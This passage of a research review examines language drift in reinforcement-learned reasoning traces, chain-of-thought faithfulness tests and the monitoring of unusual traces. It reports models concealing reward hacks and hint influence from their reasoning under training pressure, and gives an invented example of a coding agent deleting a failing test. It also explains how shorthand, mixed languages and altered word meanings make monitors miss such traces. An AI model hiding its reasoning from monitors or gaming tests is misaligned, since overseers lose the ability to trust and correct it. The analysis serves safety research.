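where $\pi$ is the model's probability distribution and $z$ is a possible trace. The sum runs over every trace the model might write, so wording matters only if it affects the answer. If a model is right 80% of the time after a plain English trace and 80% of the time after a garbled one, any mixture of the two earns the same average reward.

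Sullivan and Koller prove that this kind of reward permits unlimited drift, while supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example traces, does not. They define drift with KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\text{human}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

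This number is large when the model gives very low probability to text that people would write. Fine-tuning on fixed examples limits how large it can get, because a model that drifted far enough would fit its examples worse. The limit can still be very high, and fine-tuning on gibberish would teach gibberish. The number can also be large when most readers would see no drift. A model that always gave the same clear English solution would score high, because it would give almost no probability to the other solutions people write.

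The proof shows what the reward allows, not what will happen. The algorithm that DeepSeek used for its reasoning models, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), suggests how odd wording could spread in practice. The model writes a group of responses to each question, and response $i$, with reward $r_i$, gets an "advantage":

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If 4 of 16 responses are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The advantage applies to the whole response, so a strange word in a correct trace becomes more likely along with the calculation that produced the answer. Over many questions, these chance effects should partly cancel out, unless the word helps or tends to appear in correct traces for some other reason.

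GRPO also has a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which could slow changes in the model's language. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek gave this penalty a weight of only 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, so the penalty couldn't hold the model to the language it started with.

### Starting examples, filters and length penalties

Most developers fine-tune a model on example traces before reinforcement learning, a stage known as a cold start. The examples matter because reinforcement learning can only reward traces that the model already writes occasionally. Developers also filter the examples. For Qwen3, Alibaba removed traces that contained guesswork or incomprehensible text, or that contradicted their own final answers. For a later round of fine-tuning, DeepSeek removed R1 traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code.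 Some of these filters, such as the one for guesswork, change the reasoning as well as the style.

A length penalty can change a model's register even if the developer doesn't intend it to. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and the developer subtracts 0.0001 for each token. Dropping 500 tokens then raises the expected reward as long as it lowers the chance of a correct answer by less than 5 percentage points. Articles and pronouns are easy to drop, so the penalty favours the kind of telegraphic prose that other developers produce deliberately with terse training data. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model with a length penalty, and on logic puzzles its traces tend to start in fairly complete sentences and later lose verbs and the spaces after commas.

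Grading traces with another model can make them longer. MiniMax found that the reward model for its M1 reasoning model was biased towards long traces, and had to recalibrate it repeatedly as M1 learned to exploit the bias.

### How DeepSeek made R1 conversational

R1-Zero is the best public example of a large model trained with few constraints on its language. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained it from DeepSeek-V3-Base without cold-start fine-tuning, rewarding only accuracy and format. Over 10,400 training steps, its accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its traces were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

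The researchers attribute the switching to V3-Base's training data, which was mostly in those two languages. Sullivan and Koller point out that bilingual people also switch languages, so it is unclear how much of the switching counts as drift. The web pages in V3-Base's training data also included many answers generated by OpenAI's models, so its language wasn't purely human to begin with.

The word "wait" also became more common during R1-Zero's training. It was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek presents this as the model learning a new form of reflection. But DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, and responses suddenly became longer. The published graph appears to show counts that aren't adjusted for length, so some of the late rise may come from longer traces.

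For R1, DeepSeek chose the style deliberately:

1. R1-Zero wrote several traces for each of thousands of prompts, and the researchers kept those with correct answers and a readable format.
2. Human annotators rewrote some of the traces in a natural, conversational style.
3. A language model used these as examples to rewrite more traces, and people checked the results.

As a result, R1 uses "I" more often, while R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person. Guo and colleagues say they did this mainly to improve the product, because users find first-person reasoning more intuitive and engaging. They also warn that the style could lead people to trust the model too much, and that the style mostly reflects DeepSeek's design choices.

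DeepSeek took the opposite approach with the written solutions that followed the traces, using a prompt that requested clean, concise text and included the instruction "Avoid colloquial language." R1's casual traces and more formal answers are therefore both partly products of its training data. R1's success is not evidence that reinforcement learning favored casual reasoning because it was more accurate.

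### The language-consistency reward

The rewritten examples did not stop languages from mixing once reinforcement learning began, so DeepSeek added another term to the reward:

$$\text{Reward}_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{number of words in the target language}}{\text{total number of words}}$$

A correct trace with 98% of its words in English receives a total reward of 1.98 for accuracy and language, while a wrong trace entirely in English receives 1.00. Correctness therefore accounts for most of the difference in reward when some responses are right and others wrong. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of rewards within each group, so small differences in language can matter a lot on easy questions. If all 16 responses are correct, and half are entirely in English and half 98% in English, the fully English responses get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1.

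DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter distilled model with and without the language reward to measure the reward's effect on performance. The traces mixed languages more and more as training continued without the reward, but stayed consistent with it. Maths accuracy was about the same in both versions, and coding accuracy was slightly lower with the reward. DeepSeek plotted only one training curve for each version, so the slight drop in coding accuracy could be ordinary variation between runs. The experiment also provides little evidence about register, because "hmm, wait" and "this step requires verification" both count as English.

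Other evidence suggests that training for language consistency does not always reduce accuracy. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites an experiment on a small model in which rewarding only accuracy reduced language consistency to zero. Adding a consistency term to the reward restored it with no loss of accuracy.

DeepSeek's scores at different stages of training seem at first to show a much larger drop. The table gives scores in percent. Dev1 is the model after the cold start, and Dev2 is the model after reinforcement learning with the language reward.

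| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (maths) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 65.9 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 83.3 |

Dev1 scored 19 points lower than R1-Zero on AIME, but it had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. R1-Zero scored only 15.6% before its own reinforcement learning, so a few thousand conversational examples seem to have helped Dev1 a great deal. Guo and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the small number of examples.

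The final R1 beat R1-Zero on AIME and coding but still scored lower on CNMO and GPQA. Its more readable style may have lowered those two scores, but R1 also had extra training on writing, general questions and safety, so the results don't isolate the effect of style.

### Does readable reasoning have to cost accuracy?

Sullivan and Koller argue that some cost is unavoidable. They prove that for any limit on drift, a looser limit allows a higher expected reward. This follows from their definition, which covers the answer as well as the trace. Suppose people answer a question correctly 90% of the time, whatever reasoning they write down. A model writes exactly the same traces as people do but gives a wrong answer with probability only $\varepsilon$. Its drift is

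$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{1-\varepsilon} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{\varepsilon}$$

This is 0.37 when the model is wrong once in a thousand and 1.06 when it is wrong once in a million. It keeps growing as errors become rarer, although the traces haven't changed.

The researchers acknowledge that a change in the answers alone can produce this result. They reply that on problems most people get wrong, a model with human-like traces would have to give correct answers after bad reasoning, which would mean the words in the trace had changed meaning. But the model could instead write a new and correct argument in ordinary English. Their definition would count that as drift, even though a reader could follow every step. The theorem therefore doesn't show that readable wording lowers accuracy.

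Prover-verifier games provide more direct evidence of a downside. In 2024, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a strong model, the prover, to solve grade-school maths problems, and a much smaller one, the verifier, to judge whether the solutions were correct. The "helpful" prover earned rewards for correct solutions that the verifier accepted. A "sneaky" prover earned rewards for wrong solutions that the verifier accepted, which gave the verifier harder examples to learn from.

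Over several rounds, the helpful prover's solutions became easier for people to check under time pressure. Training only for correct answers made solutions harder to check but reached higher accuracy. The researchers call this difference a legibility tax.

This tax does not isolate the effect of register. A solution that convinces a small verifier may differ in content as well as wording, with more steps or a simpler method. The prover was also trained for two goals at once, which could lower its accuracy even if clear writing does not harm reasoning.

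### Unusual words in OpenAI's traces

OpenAI's o3 is the best-documented case of strange vocabulary. A 2025 study of scheming by Apollo Research and OpenAI found that "overshadow" was up to 60,000 times more common in o3's traces than in older web text. The ratio is so large partly because the word is rare in web text. If a word appears there once in 100 million words, a rate 60,000 times higher is about once in 1,700 words. The unusual words were more common on science questions than in the tests for scheming, so they weren't a reaction to safety tests.

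In March 2026, OpenAI published *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, which follows part of o3's reinforcement learning before any safety training. The words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" were rare at first, then became more common and more often referred to whoever or whatever was grading or monitoring the model. The researchers found these terms only after extensive reading. They are harder to spot than "disclaim" or "illusions", which sometimes appear in broken, repetitive text. The model also reasoned more about grading as training went on, so some of the increase reflects a change in subject rather than vocabulary.

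In the same study, the model used "Redwood", the name of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, for almost anything to do with safety or evaluation. The word appeared up to about 0.35 times per 1,000 tokens in one test. The model's grammar could also be odd, as in "using code to compute is parted of conversation".

OpenAI's system card for a later model, GPT-5.3-Codex, reports measurements by Apollo Research of non-Latin characters in the model's reasoning. These made up 0.55% of reasoning tokens, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5 and 0.012% for a version of GPT-5.2. Online discussions of drift often quote the 0.55% as a figure for foreign words.

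The foreign words often made sense in the surrounding English sentence. They were more common when the model was stuck in a loop, so a few looping traces may account for much of the average. The measure also misses words from languages that use the Latin alphabet, such as French and Spanish.

Newer traces are not necessarily closer to ordinary prose. In the September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the UK AI Security Institute found Astra's reasoning more compressed than that of GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. The institute could generally follow the reasoning but found more phrases with no clear meaning, some of which it expected would make sense with more context.

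None of these measurements shows whether the unusual words affected accuracy. Sullivan and Koller cite a 2025 study by Jose in which removing illegible passages from traces considerably lowered performance. This suggests that the passages help the model, but it might do just as well if it wrote the same steps clearly.

### The 2026 dispute over drift

Researchers disagreed publicly in 2026 about why some models' traces are so strange. Some think words and meanings will shift by default during reinforcement learning, while others think the strangest traces come from avoidable problems in training. Neither side thinks models are inventing a complete new language.

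One side expects the language of reasoning traces to drift unless something in training prevents it. People who write notes only for themselves develop private shorthand, and a model rewarded only for outcomes has no more reason than they do to be clear to others. R1-Zero's mixed languages and the changing meanings of words in o3's traces fit this view. Its supporters argue that models with readable traces aren't counterexamples, because most developers fine-tune on readable traces, filter traces or let a grader see them. Claude's traces are readable, for example, but Anthropic reportedly trained earlier versions directly on their traces and used reasoning from those versions to start training later ones.

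The other side thinks that a model mostly keeps the style it starts with, and that bad data or faulty training explains the strangest cases. They point out that models from Google, xAI, Alibaba and other developers, some of them more capable than o3, write much more readable traces than o3 does. They also suspect that OpenAI trained GPT-5 partly on o3's reasoning. If so, the vocabulary the two models share counts as only one piece of evidence for drift.

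DeepSeek-V3.2's shorthand offers some support for this second view. In one puzzle about animals, the model abbreviated "Dog" to "Dg" and "Fish" to "Fs". Each abbreviation takes two tokens, one more than the full word. Replacing the abbreviations in a later passage with full words reduced it from 92 tokens to 89. A shorthand optimised for the length penalty should save tokens, so this looks more like an imitation of human notes.

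Another model's Chinese contained a mistake people make when they type by sound and pick the wrong character, which also suggests copying. But DeepSeek trained V3.2 with a language-consistency reward, so we can't tell from its traces what would happen without one.

R1-Zero is a better test, though it doesn't settle the question. In Jose's ratings, where a higher score means less legible, R1-Zero scored 4.59 and R1 scored 4.30. If these ratings are reliable, all of DeepSeek's work on readability made only a small difference, and R1-Zero, which was trained without it, had not drifted very far. But supporters of the second view doubt that R1 is as hard to read as these ratings suggest, so they can't rely much on this comparison.

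The o3 case may combine two problems. According to one researcher who studied it, the repeated strings of words such as "disclaim" appeared almost entirely after safety training, when OpenAI fine-tuned the traces directly. The changes in meaning had started earlier. The repetition could be a side effect of the later training, while the new meanings are better evidence for drift during reinforcement learning. The timing also means training directly on traces doesn't always make them more readable.

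The two views make different predictions about a model that starts with clean, readable traces and then goes through long reinforcement learning with a reward based only on outcomes. The first predicts that the model's language will move away from ordinary usage as training continues, in different directions in different runs. The second predicts that its traces will stay readable, and that if a model starts with messy traces, they will stay messy or get worse.

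A good experiment would train several copies from each starting point, with no length penalty, language reward or later fine-tuning of the traces. It would check whether words kept their usual meanings, because counting strange words would miss a change like the one in "watchers". Repeating the training with a length penalty would show how much of the change was due to compression.

Sullivan and Koller have done part of this by comparing reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. They found more drift under reinforcement learning when the task required behaviour the model didn't already have. Separate runs from the same model and data also developed different language, as expected under the first view.

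In one of their examples, a 1-billion-parameter model trained on grade-school maths confused the price of a dog with the price of grooming it. The model's use of words could have drifted, but this could also be an ordinary mistake by a small model.

Evidence from commercial models is harder to use because companies disclose little about how they train them. Supporters of the first view can attribute any readable trace to an undisclosed constraint, and supporters of the second can attribute any unreadable one to an undisclosed fault. The public evidence suggests that some drift occurs when training rewards only outcomes, but severe drift looks avoidable because many capable models have readable traces.

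### Setting a trace's style by request

Many style experiments ask for a register in the prompt. With a reasoning model, this tests how register affects reasoning only if the model follows the instruction in its trace. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (March 2026) tested how often 13 models followed instructions about their traces. It paired questions from existing benchmarks with instructions such as writing the trace entirely in lowercase, avoiding certain words or adding a given word to every sentence. Compliance ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. The models often noted in the trace that they were breaking the instruction and then kept breaking it.

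Larger models complied somewhat more often, but compliance fell with longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning. For one 7-billion-parameter model, it fell by more than a factor of ten during training on maths. OpenAI says it doesn't yet know why compliance is so low.

Low compliance makes a real effect of style hard to detect. Suppose casual reasoning lowers accuracy by 10 points, and the instruction to reason casually has no other effect. If only 15.4% of traces comply, the average loss across all replies is

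$$0.154 \times 10 \approx 1.5 \text{ points}$$

Detecting this would take about $1/0.154^2 \approx 42$ times as many problems as with full compliance. Analysing only the compliant traces would bias the result, because short traces are more often compliant and easy problems tend to have short traces.

These tests may underestimate control over register, because one capital letter breaks a lowercase rule, while a trace can contain a formal sentence and still be mostly casual. Requests for concision have some effect, as Carlon, Ginis and Algaba found with Qwen3-14B. Control also varies between versions of a model. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* tested whether a request could set the language of the trace. Four versions trained with the same recipe scored 62.5%, 44.8%, 0% and 0%.

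GPT-6 Astra follows such instructions much more often. OpenAI found that it complied in 60.9% of traces between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, compared with 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking and 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparing traces of similar length matters because shorter ones are easier to control.

On one physics problem, OpenAI told all three models to alternate uppercase and lowercase letters in their traces. GPT-5.5 spent much of its trace discussing the instruction, Sol switched mostly to symbols, and Astra complied. All three got the right answer, but one problem isn't enough to show that the unusual capitals were harmless. Because models can respond so differently to the same instruction, researchers need to read the traces before attributing a change in accuracy to the requested style. Many commercial models show users only a summary of the reasoning, so researchers often can't do this.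 Training on restyled traces, as Roger and Li and Zhou did, avoids this problem, but it also changes the model's weights.

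## Whether style affects faithfulness

Suppose a multiple-choice question comes with a note that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B, and a model picks B because of the note. The model might write a polished derivation of B that never mentions the professor. That explanation would be unfaithful, because it gives a reason that didn't produce the answer. If the model instead wrote "prof says B. cant check integral. go B.", the explanation would be faithful despite its clumsy style, because it gives the professor's opinion as the reason.

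If the professor is right, both traces also end in a correct answer, so accuracy can't distinguish them. Researchers have no independent record of how a model reached its answer, so they have to test faithfulness indirectly. They either edit the trace and check whether the answer changes, or plant something in the question and check whether the trace mentions it.

### Cutting, damaging and rewording a trace

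Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, edited traces from a 175-billion-parameter chat model on eight multiple-choice tests. They collected 100 traces per question, with an average of four sentences each, and made four kinds of edit:

1. They cut the trace after each sentence, asked for an answer, and compared it with the answer the model gave after the full trace.
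2. They had another model put a mistake into one sentence, then let the original model continue from there.
3. They had a model that couldn't see the question paraphrase the beginning of the trace, and again let the original model continue.
4. They replaced the whole trace with a string of dots.

In one question, 30% of a fictional population own a TV, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model correctly multiplied 0.30 by 0.24 to get 7.2%. When 24% was changed to 20% in the trace, the model continued to 6%. That was not among the options, and the model chose 4.67%, so the trace clearly influenced its answer.

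The scores below are roughly the average share of answers that an edit changed, so 0 means the trace made no difference. Accuracy is in percent.

| Test | Score after cutting | Score after a mistake | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| MMLU | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 | 71 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 |
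| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

On LogiQA, the reasoning trace often changed the answer but raised accuracy by only 1 point, because it corrected only slightly more answers than it spoiled. Answers depended on the trace about as much on HellaSwag as on MMLU, and on HellaSwag the trace made the model less accurate. A style that leaves accuracy unchanged could therefore still change how much the answer depends on the trace.

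A low score doesn't prove that a trace is unfaithful, because a model may be able to answer an easy science question without the trace and still give the real reason for its answer in it. Lanham and colleagues also found that, on seven of the eight tests, reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than a 175-billion-parameter model's, probably because the larger model could answer more questions without a trace.

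The dots never raised accuracy, and on two tests they lowered it slightly. The paraphrases left accuracy almost unchanged, which suggests that the original wording carried no hidden information the model needed. Roger's later experiment with training on paraphrases supported the same conclusion. But the paraphrase test provides little evidence about register. In the printed example, "Based on these characteristics" becomes "In summary", and both versions are plain expository prose.

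In a footnote, Lanham and colleagues raise the possibility that a reasoning trace written in a cautious, thoughtful style might lead the model to imitate a careful person and answer better, even if the trace doesn't describe how the model found the answer. Style would then improve accuracy without improving faithfulness. They did not test this, and they cite earlier work by Wei and colleagues as evidence against it.

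### The final line of the trace

Editing tests can also give misleading results when traces end differently. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave Qwen 2.5-3B worked solutions to 300 GSM8K problems and corrupted the last third of each solution by swapping arithmetic operations and adding one to numbers. With the usual last line, "The answer is X", the corruption lowered accuracy by 76 points. After Garcia deleted only that line, the same kind of corruption lowered it by 4 points, from 96% to 92%.

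Garcia describes this as a 19-fold reduction. The ratio is imprecise because the divisor is so small (a loss of 5 points instead of 4 would make it 15-fold), but the difference between 76 and 4 points is very large. With the line in place, the test mostly measured whether the model copied a stated answer.

In another test, models received correct reasoning with a wrong answer in the last line. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters gave that wrong answer 63% to 100% of the time, Phi-4 with 14 billion did so 30% of the time, and Qwen 2.5-32B did so about 1% of the time. The problem may be small for the largest current models, which Garcia did not test. When the models wrote their own reasoning, they rarely settled on an answer early, so copying the last line of supplied reasoning doesn't mean they ignore their own.

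A formal solution tends to end with "The answer is therefore 18", while a telegraphic one may stop at "9 × 2 = 18". The two could score differently on an editing test just because of that last line. Garcia also recommends checking how often the model can answer from the question alone. If it usually can, its answers will stay the same when the trace is damaged, whatever the style.

*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) varies the format of the trace. Its standard prompt requires numbered steps with separate fields for the subgoal, the reasoning and the result. As a check, it let Qwen3-30B write maths solutions without that template, then had DeepSeek V4 Pro divide the text into steps without changing the wording. It then examined how its faithfulness measures related to Qwen's uncertainty and to whether Qwen's answers were correct. This tests whether the measures work on free-form text, not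 whether dropping the template makes a trace more faithful.

### Planting a hint

The other main test changes the question instead of the trace. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues put biasing examples into prompts. According to Lanham and colleagues, the models' answers followed the bias while their traces gave other explanations. In 2025, Anthropic applied the idea to reasoning models, using six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

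Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 questions. Each model answered a question first without a hint, then with a hint that pointed to a randomly chosen wrong option. Young counted the hint as influential only if the model switched to that option, and checked only those traces for an acknowledgment of the hint. This restriction is needed because a trace can faithfully omit a hint that had no effect on the answer.

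The five hints that added text to the question changed the answer in 10,276 of 29,880 runs, or about a third. Young graded the traces in two ways. The first used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the trace depended on the hint to reach its answer. The second used a keyword search to accept any trace with a phrase such as "professor believes", and a vote by three other models to grade the rest. The table gives the percentage of influenced traces that each method counted as faithful.

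| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Keywords, then three models |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer before | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| Hidden data gives this answer | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The grading software expects this answer | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Someone obtained this answer without permission | 79.4 | 88.4 |

For the professor hint, the keyword search and the judge differ by 43 points. A model can mention the professor in its trace and then claim to have reached the same answer independently. The keyword search counts this as acknowledgement, but a judge checking whether the answer depended on the hint does not. With Sonnet as the judge, scores ranged from 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its score in Anthropic's study. Young attributes the increase to more explicit hints, a broader definition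 of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model.

Keyword grading is also a problem for research on style. "The prof reckons it's B" and "the professor believes that the answer is B" disclose the same influence, but a search written for the second phrase could miss the first. A model that writes casually might look less faithful only because it used different words.

Some switches may have had nothing to do with the hint. If 6% of answers would change on any rerun, and a third of those changes landed on the hinted option, chance would produce about 120 switches per hint. That would be a small part of the 3,232 switches after the unauthorised answers, but nearly a fifth of the 650 after the claim about an earlier choice. A trace that leaves out the hint isn't unfaithful if the hint didn't cause the switch, so the 35.5% in the table may be somewhat too low. Young used a temperature of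 zero, which makes chance switches less common but doesn't eliminate them.

Young also compared traces with final answers, using keywords alone. About 87.5% of traces acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Final answers are usually more polished than traces, but this gap is weak evidence that polish reduces faithfulness. The prompt asked the model to select exactly one option, and a short reply to that request has little room to explain how the model chose. Young interprets the gap as suppression, which is possible, but brevity alone could produce a similar gap.

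### Brief traces and missing reasons

Brevity complicates hint tests in general. A trace can leave out the hint because it leaves out most things. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that an unmentioned hint may be a sign of an incomplete trace, not an unfaithful one, and proposes sampling the model repeatedly to tell them apart. If $n$ samples follow the hint and $c$ of them mention it, the chance that at least one of $k$ samples mentions it is

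$$\text{faithful@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

If two of ten samples that follow the hint mention it, a trace picked at random has a 20% chance of mentioning it. Three different traces picked from the ten have a 53% chance (1 − 56/120) of including at least one mention. If the model never mentions the hint, the chance is zero however many samples the researchers draw.

This is a sensible way to find out whether a model can report an influence. It is less reassuring for someone who reads one trace, because the other eight of those ten still omit the reason for the answer. A comparison between terse and full styles should therefore report both figures. (The terse replies in *CAVEWOMAN* that were correct but no longer matched the full ones don't settle this, since that test measured agreement between texts and not faithfulness.)

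The evidence on length is inconsistent. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* cites a 2025 study by Chua and Evans in which models trained to reason for longer mentioned biasing features more often. In Anthropic's hint study, however, the unfaithful traces were longer than the faithful ones. Young found no consistent pattern across models. OLMo-3-7B-Think wrote the longest traces, with a median of 3,818 tokens, and scored 56.9% on faithfulness, while gpt-oss-120b scored 84.9% with a median of 951. These models differ in many ways besides length, so the comparison is weak evidence of what would happen if one model wrote less.

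Task difficulty may matter too. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that a model has to write out its reasoning on sufficiently hard tasks because the trace serves as its working memory. That should make traces on hard problems more informative. Yet Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, found that on harder tasks a monitor was worse at detecting the influence of planted hints. Both may be true, since following a hint takes almost no reasoning even when the problem is hard.

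### Pressure on the wording

Korbak and colleagues warn that training a reasoning trace to follow a certain style could make it less faithful, because a reward for style affects the model's wording for reasons unrelated to how it reached the answer. They also note that supervising the reasoning could make it safer.

The clearest example of such pressure is a small Google training run, which the company analysed to estimate the effect of training directly on a model's written reasoning. The results are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was not part of any production model, so the results do not measure Gemini 4 Argon itself. Google looked for reward hacks, which are shortcuts that score well without doing the task properly.

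During training, hacking-related terms in the traces became 61% less frequent, but features of the model's solutions that Google associates with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the trace did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions.

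The 61% is a fall in the frequency of certain words, and the number of hacks that the model disclosed probably fell much less. Suppose there were 100 hacks at the start and, in line with the 26% rise, 126 at the end. The number disclosed would be

$$100\times(1-0.112)=88.8 \quad\text{at the start, and}\quad 126\times(1-0.364)\approx 80.1 \quad\text{at the end}$$

That is a drop of about 10%. If this estimate is right, the model still mentioned most of its hacks but used fewer of the obvious words for them. The calculation is rough, because the features Google tracked are not a direct count of hacks. But it suggests that the pressure affected both the model's vocabulary and its disclosure, and counting suspicious words would not separate the two effects.

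None of this tests formality. "This solution exploits a flaw in the test suite" and "lol just hardcode it" disclose the same kind of shortcut, and a penalty for disclosed shortcuts gives the model a reason to avoid both. Google did not assign the model a formal or casual style either. But a reward for style could accidentally discourage disclosure too. Korbak and colleagues give "Let's hack" as an example of what models write when they exploit a flaw in their rewards. A grader that preferred formal prose would score that sentence lower. The model could respond by rewording it, which would not make the trace less faithful, or by leaving it out, which would.

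A penalty for moving away from a reference model may also make reasoning traces less faithful. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that models trained with such a penalty learned to hack while their traces described solving the problem, plausibly because the reference model seldom wrote about cheating and the penalty therefore discouraged any mention of it. Such a penalty could keep the prose ordinary and readable while the model's behaviour changed.

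Models can also fail to mention an exploit even without pressure on their wording. According to Young, Anthropic's study found that models taught by reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned the exploit less than 2% of the time.

Xiong and colleagues found that the choice of training tasks affects how well a monitor can use the trace to detect a hint's influence, even when the reward covers only accuracy and format. They scored detection by multiplying the share of influenced cases the monitor caught by the share of uninfluenced cases it correctly passed. For a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the best score was 0.42 after training on maths, code and science, and 0.57 when the researchers added training on following explicit instructions. For Qwen3-4B, the scores were 0.54 and 0.64.

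The added stage also increased the total amount of training, so the type of task may not explain all of the gains. Xiong and colleagues link the gains mainly to more predictable responses and more attention to the prompt, not to answers that depend more on the trace. A model that pays more attention to its prompt might mention a hint more often for that reason alone. Better task performance did not reliably come with better faithfulness scores.

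### A direct test of style

To find out whether register itself affects faithfulness, researchers would need to give a model the same questions and hints and randomly assign the style in which it reasons. The model has to write each trace in the assigned style, because a careful rewrite of a finished trace would keep every mention of a hint and so leave the mention rates equal. Many reasoning models ignore requests about the style of their traces, so it would be more reliable to train two copies of the model on the same solutions, rewritten formally for one and casually for the other. The two sets of rewrites should match in steps, checks, length and number of disclosures.

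The researchers would then compare mention rates only where the hint changed the answer. But style might also affect how often that happens. Suppose a hint sways the formal copy on 200 questions and the casual copy on the same 200 plus another 100:

| | Formal copy | Casual copy |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions on the 200 shared questions | 140 (70%) | 140 (70%) |
| Mentions on the other 100 | not influenced | 40 (40%) |
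| Overall mention rate | 70% | 60% |

The two copies are equally faithful on every question where they can be compared. The formal copy looks 10 points more faithful overall because the two differ in how easily a hint sways them. A good report would give the influence rate, the overall mention rate and the mention rate on the comparable questions separately. Repeated runs without a hint would show how many answers change by chance.

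A judge may recognise a formal disclosure more easily than an informal one. The researchers could therefore have another model restate each trace in one neutral style before grading, then check a sample by hand for disclosures that the restatement lost or added. If they also ran editing tests, every trace would have to end with the same kind of answer line.

An experiment needs about 360 influenced cases per style to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between mention rates of 60% and 70%. If hints change a third of answers, as they did in Young's study, each copy would need to answer roughly 1,000 hinted questions. Several pairs of copies would be better than one pair, because two training runs can differ for reasons unrelated to style.

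## Monitoring reasoning written in informal or unusual language

A monitor can't use a reasoning trace it can't follow, even if the trace gives the true reason for an answer. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Traces are a large part of that evidence. In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitors that read the traces did much better in almost every test than monitors that saw only actions and final answers.

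Odd wording can cause a monitor to miss a reasoning trace that describes bad behaviour, or to raise a false alarm about a harmless one.

### Four kinds of text

Suppose a coding agent can't get a test to pass and decides to delete the test. These invented traces all record the decision, except perhaps the last:

| Kind of text | Example | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Informal but clear | "ugh test 4 still failing. gonna just delete it lol" | A search for formal phrases misses it |
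| Private shorthand | "t4 x, rm, g ok" | The monitor misreads it or skips it |
| Mixed languages | "test 4 一直失败, so 直接删掉" ("keeps failing, so just delete it") | A reader without Chinese misses it, or takes the switch for concealment |
| No recoverable meaning | "ledger overshadow vantage, disclaim disclaim" | The monitor has to guess |

Informal text is the easiest of these to read, and the main risk in monitoring it is false alarms. Programmers "nuke" a cache, "kill" a child process and "hack together" a script without doing anything wrong. A keyword filter would flag these phrases but miss the casual confession in the first row.

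Private shorthand is most likely to mislead a monitor when it looks like ordinary English. A careful reader will stop at "g ok" because it looks strange. But when OpenAI's o3 wrote "watchers" to mean whoever was grading it, a monitor could have taken the word literally and misread the reasoning without noticing.

A reader who knows both languages can fully understand reasoning that mixes them. Many large models know both, so human reviewers and small, cheap monitor models are the most likely to miss something.

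Text with no recoverable meaning gives no evidence about whether the reasoning is safe. A monitor that can only choose between "safe" and "unsafe" has to guess, so it should have a third option, "can't tell". Whether meaning is recoverable depends on the reader and how much context they have.

False alarms matter because serious misbehaviour is usually rare. If 10 traces in 10,000 describe sabotage and the monitor wrongly flags 5% of the rest, reviewers get about 500 false alarms. If harmless slang doubles the false-alarm rate, they get about 1,000 and still have at most 10 real cases to find.

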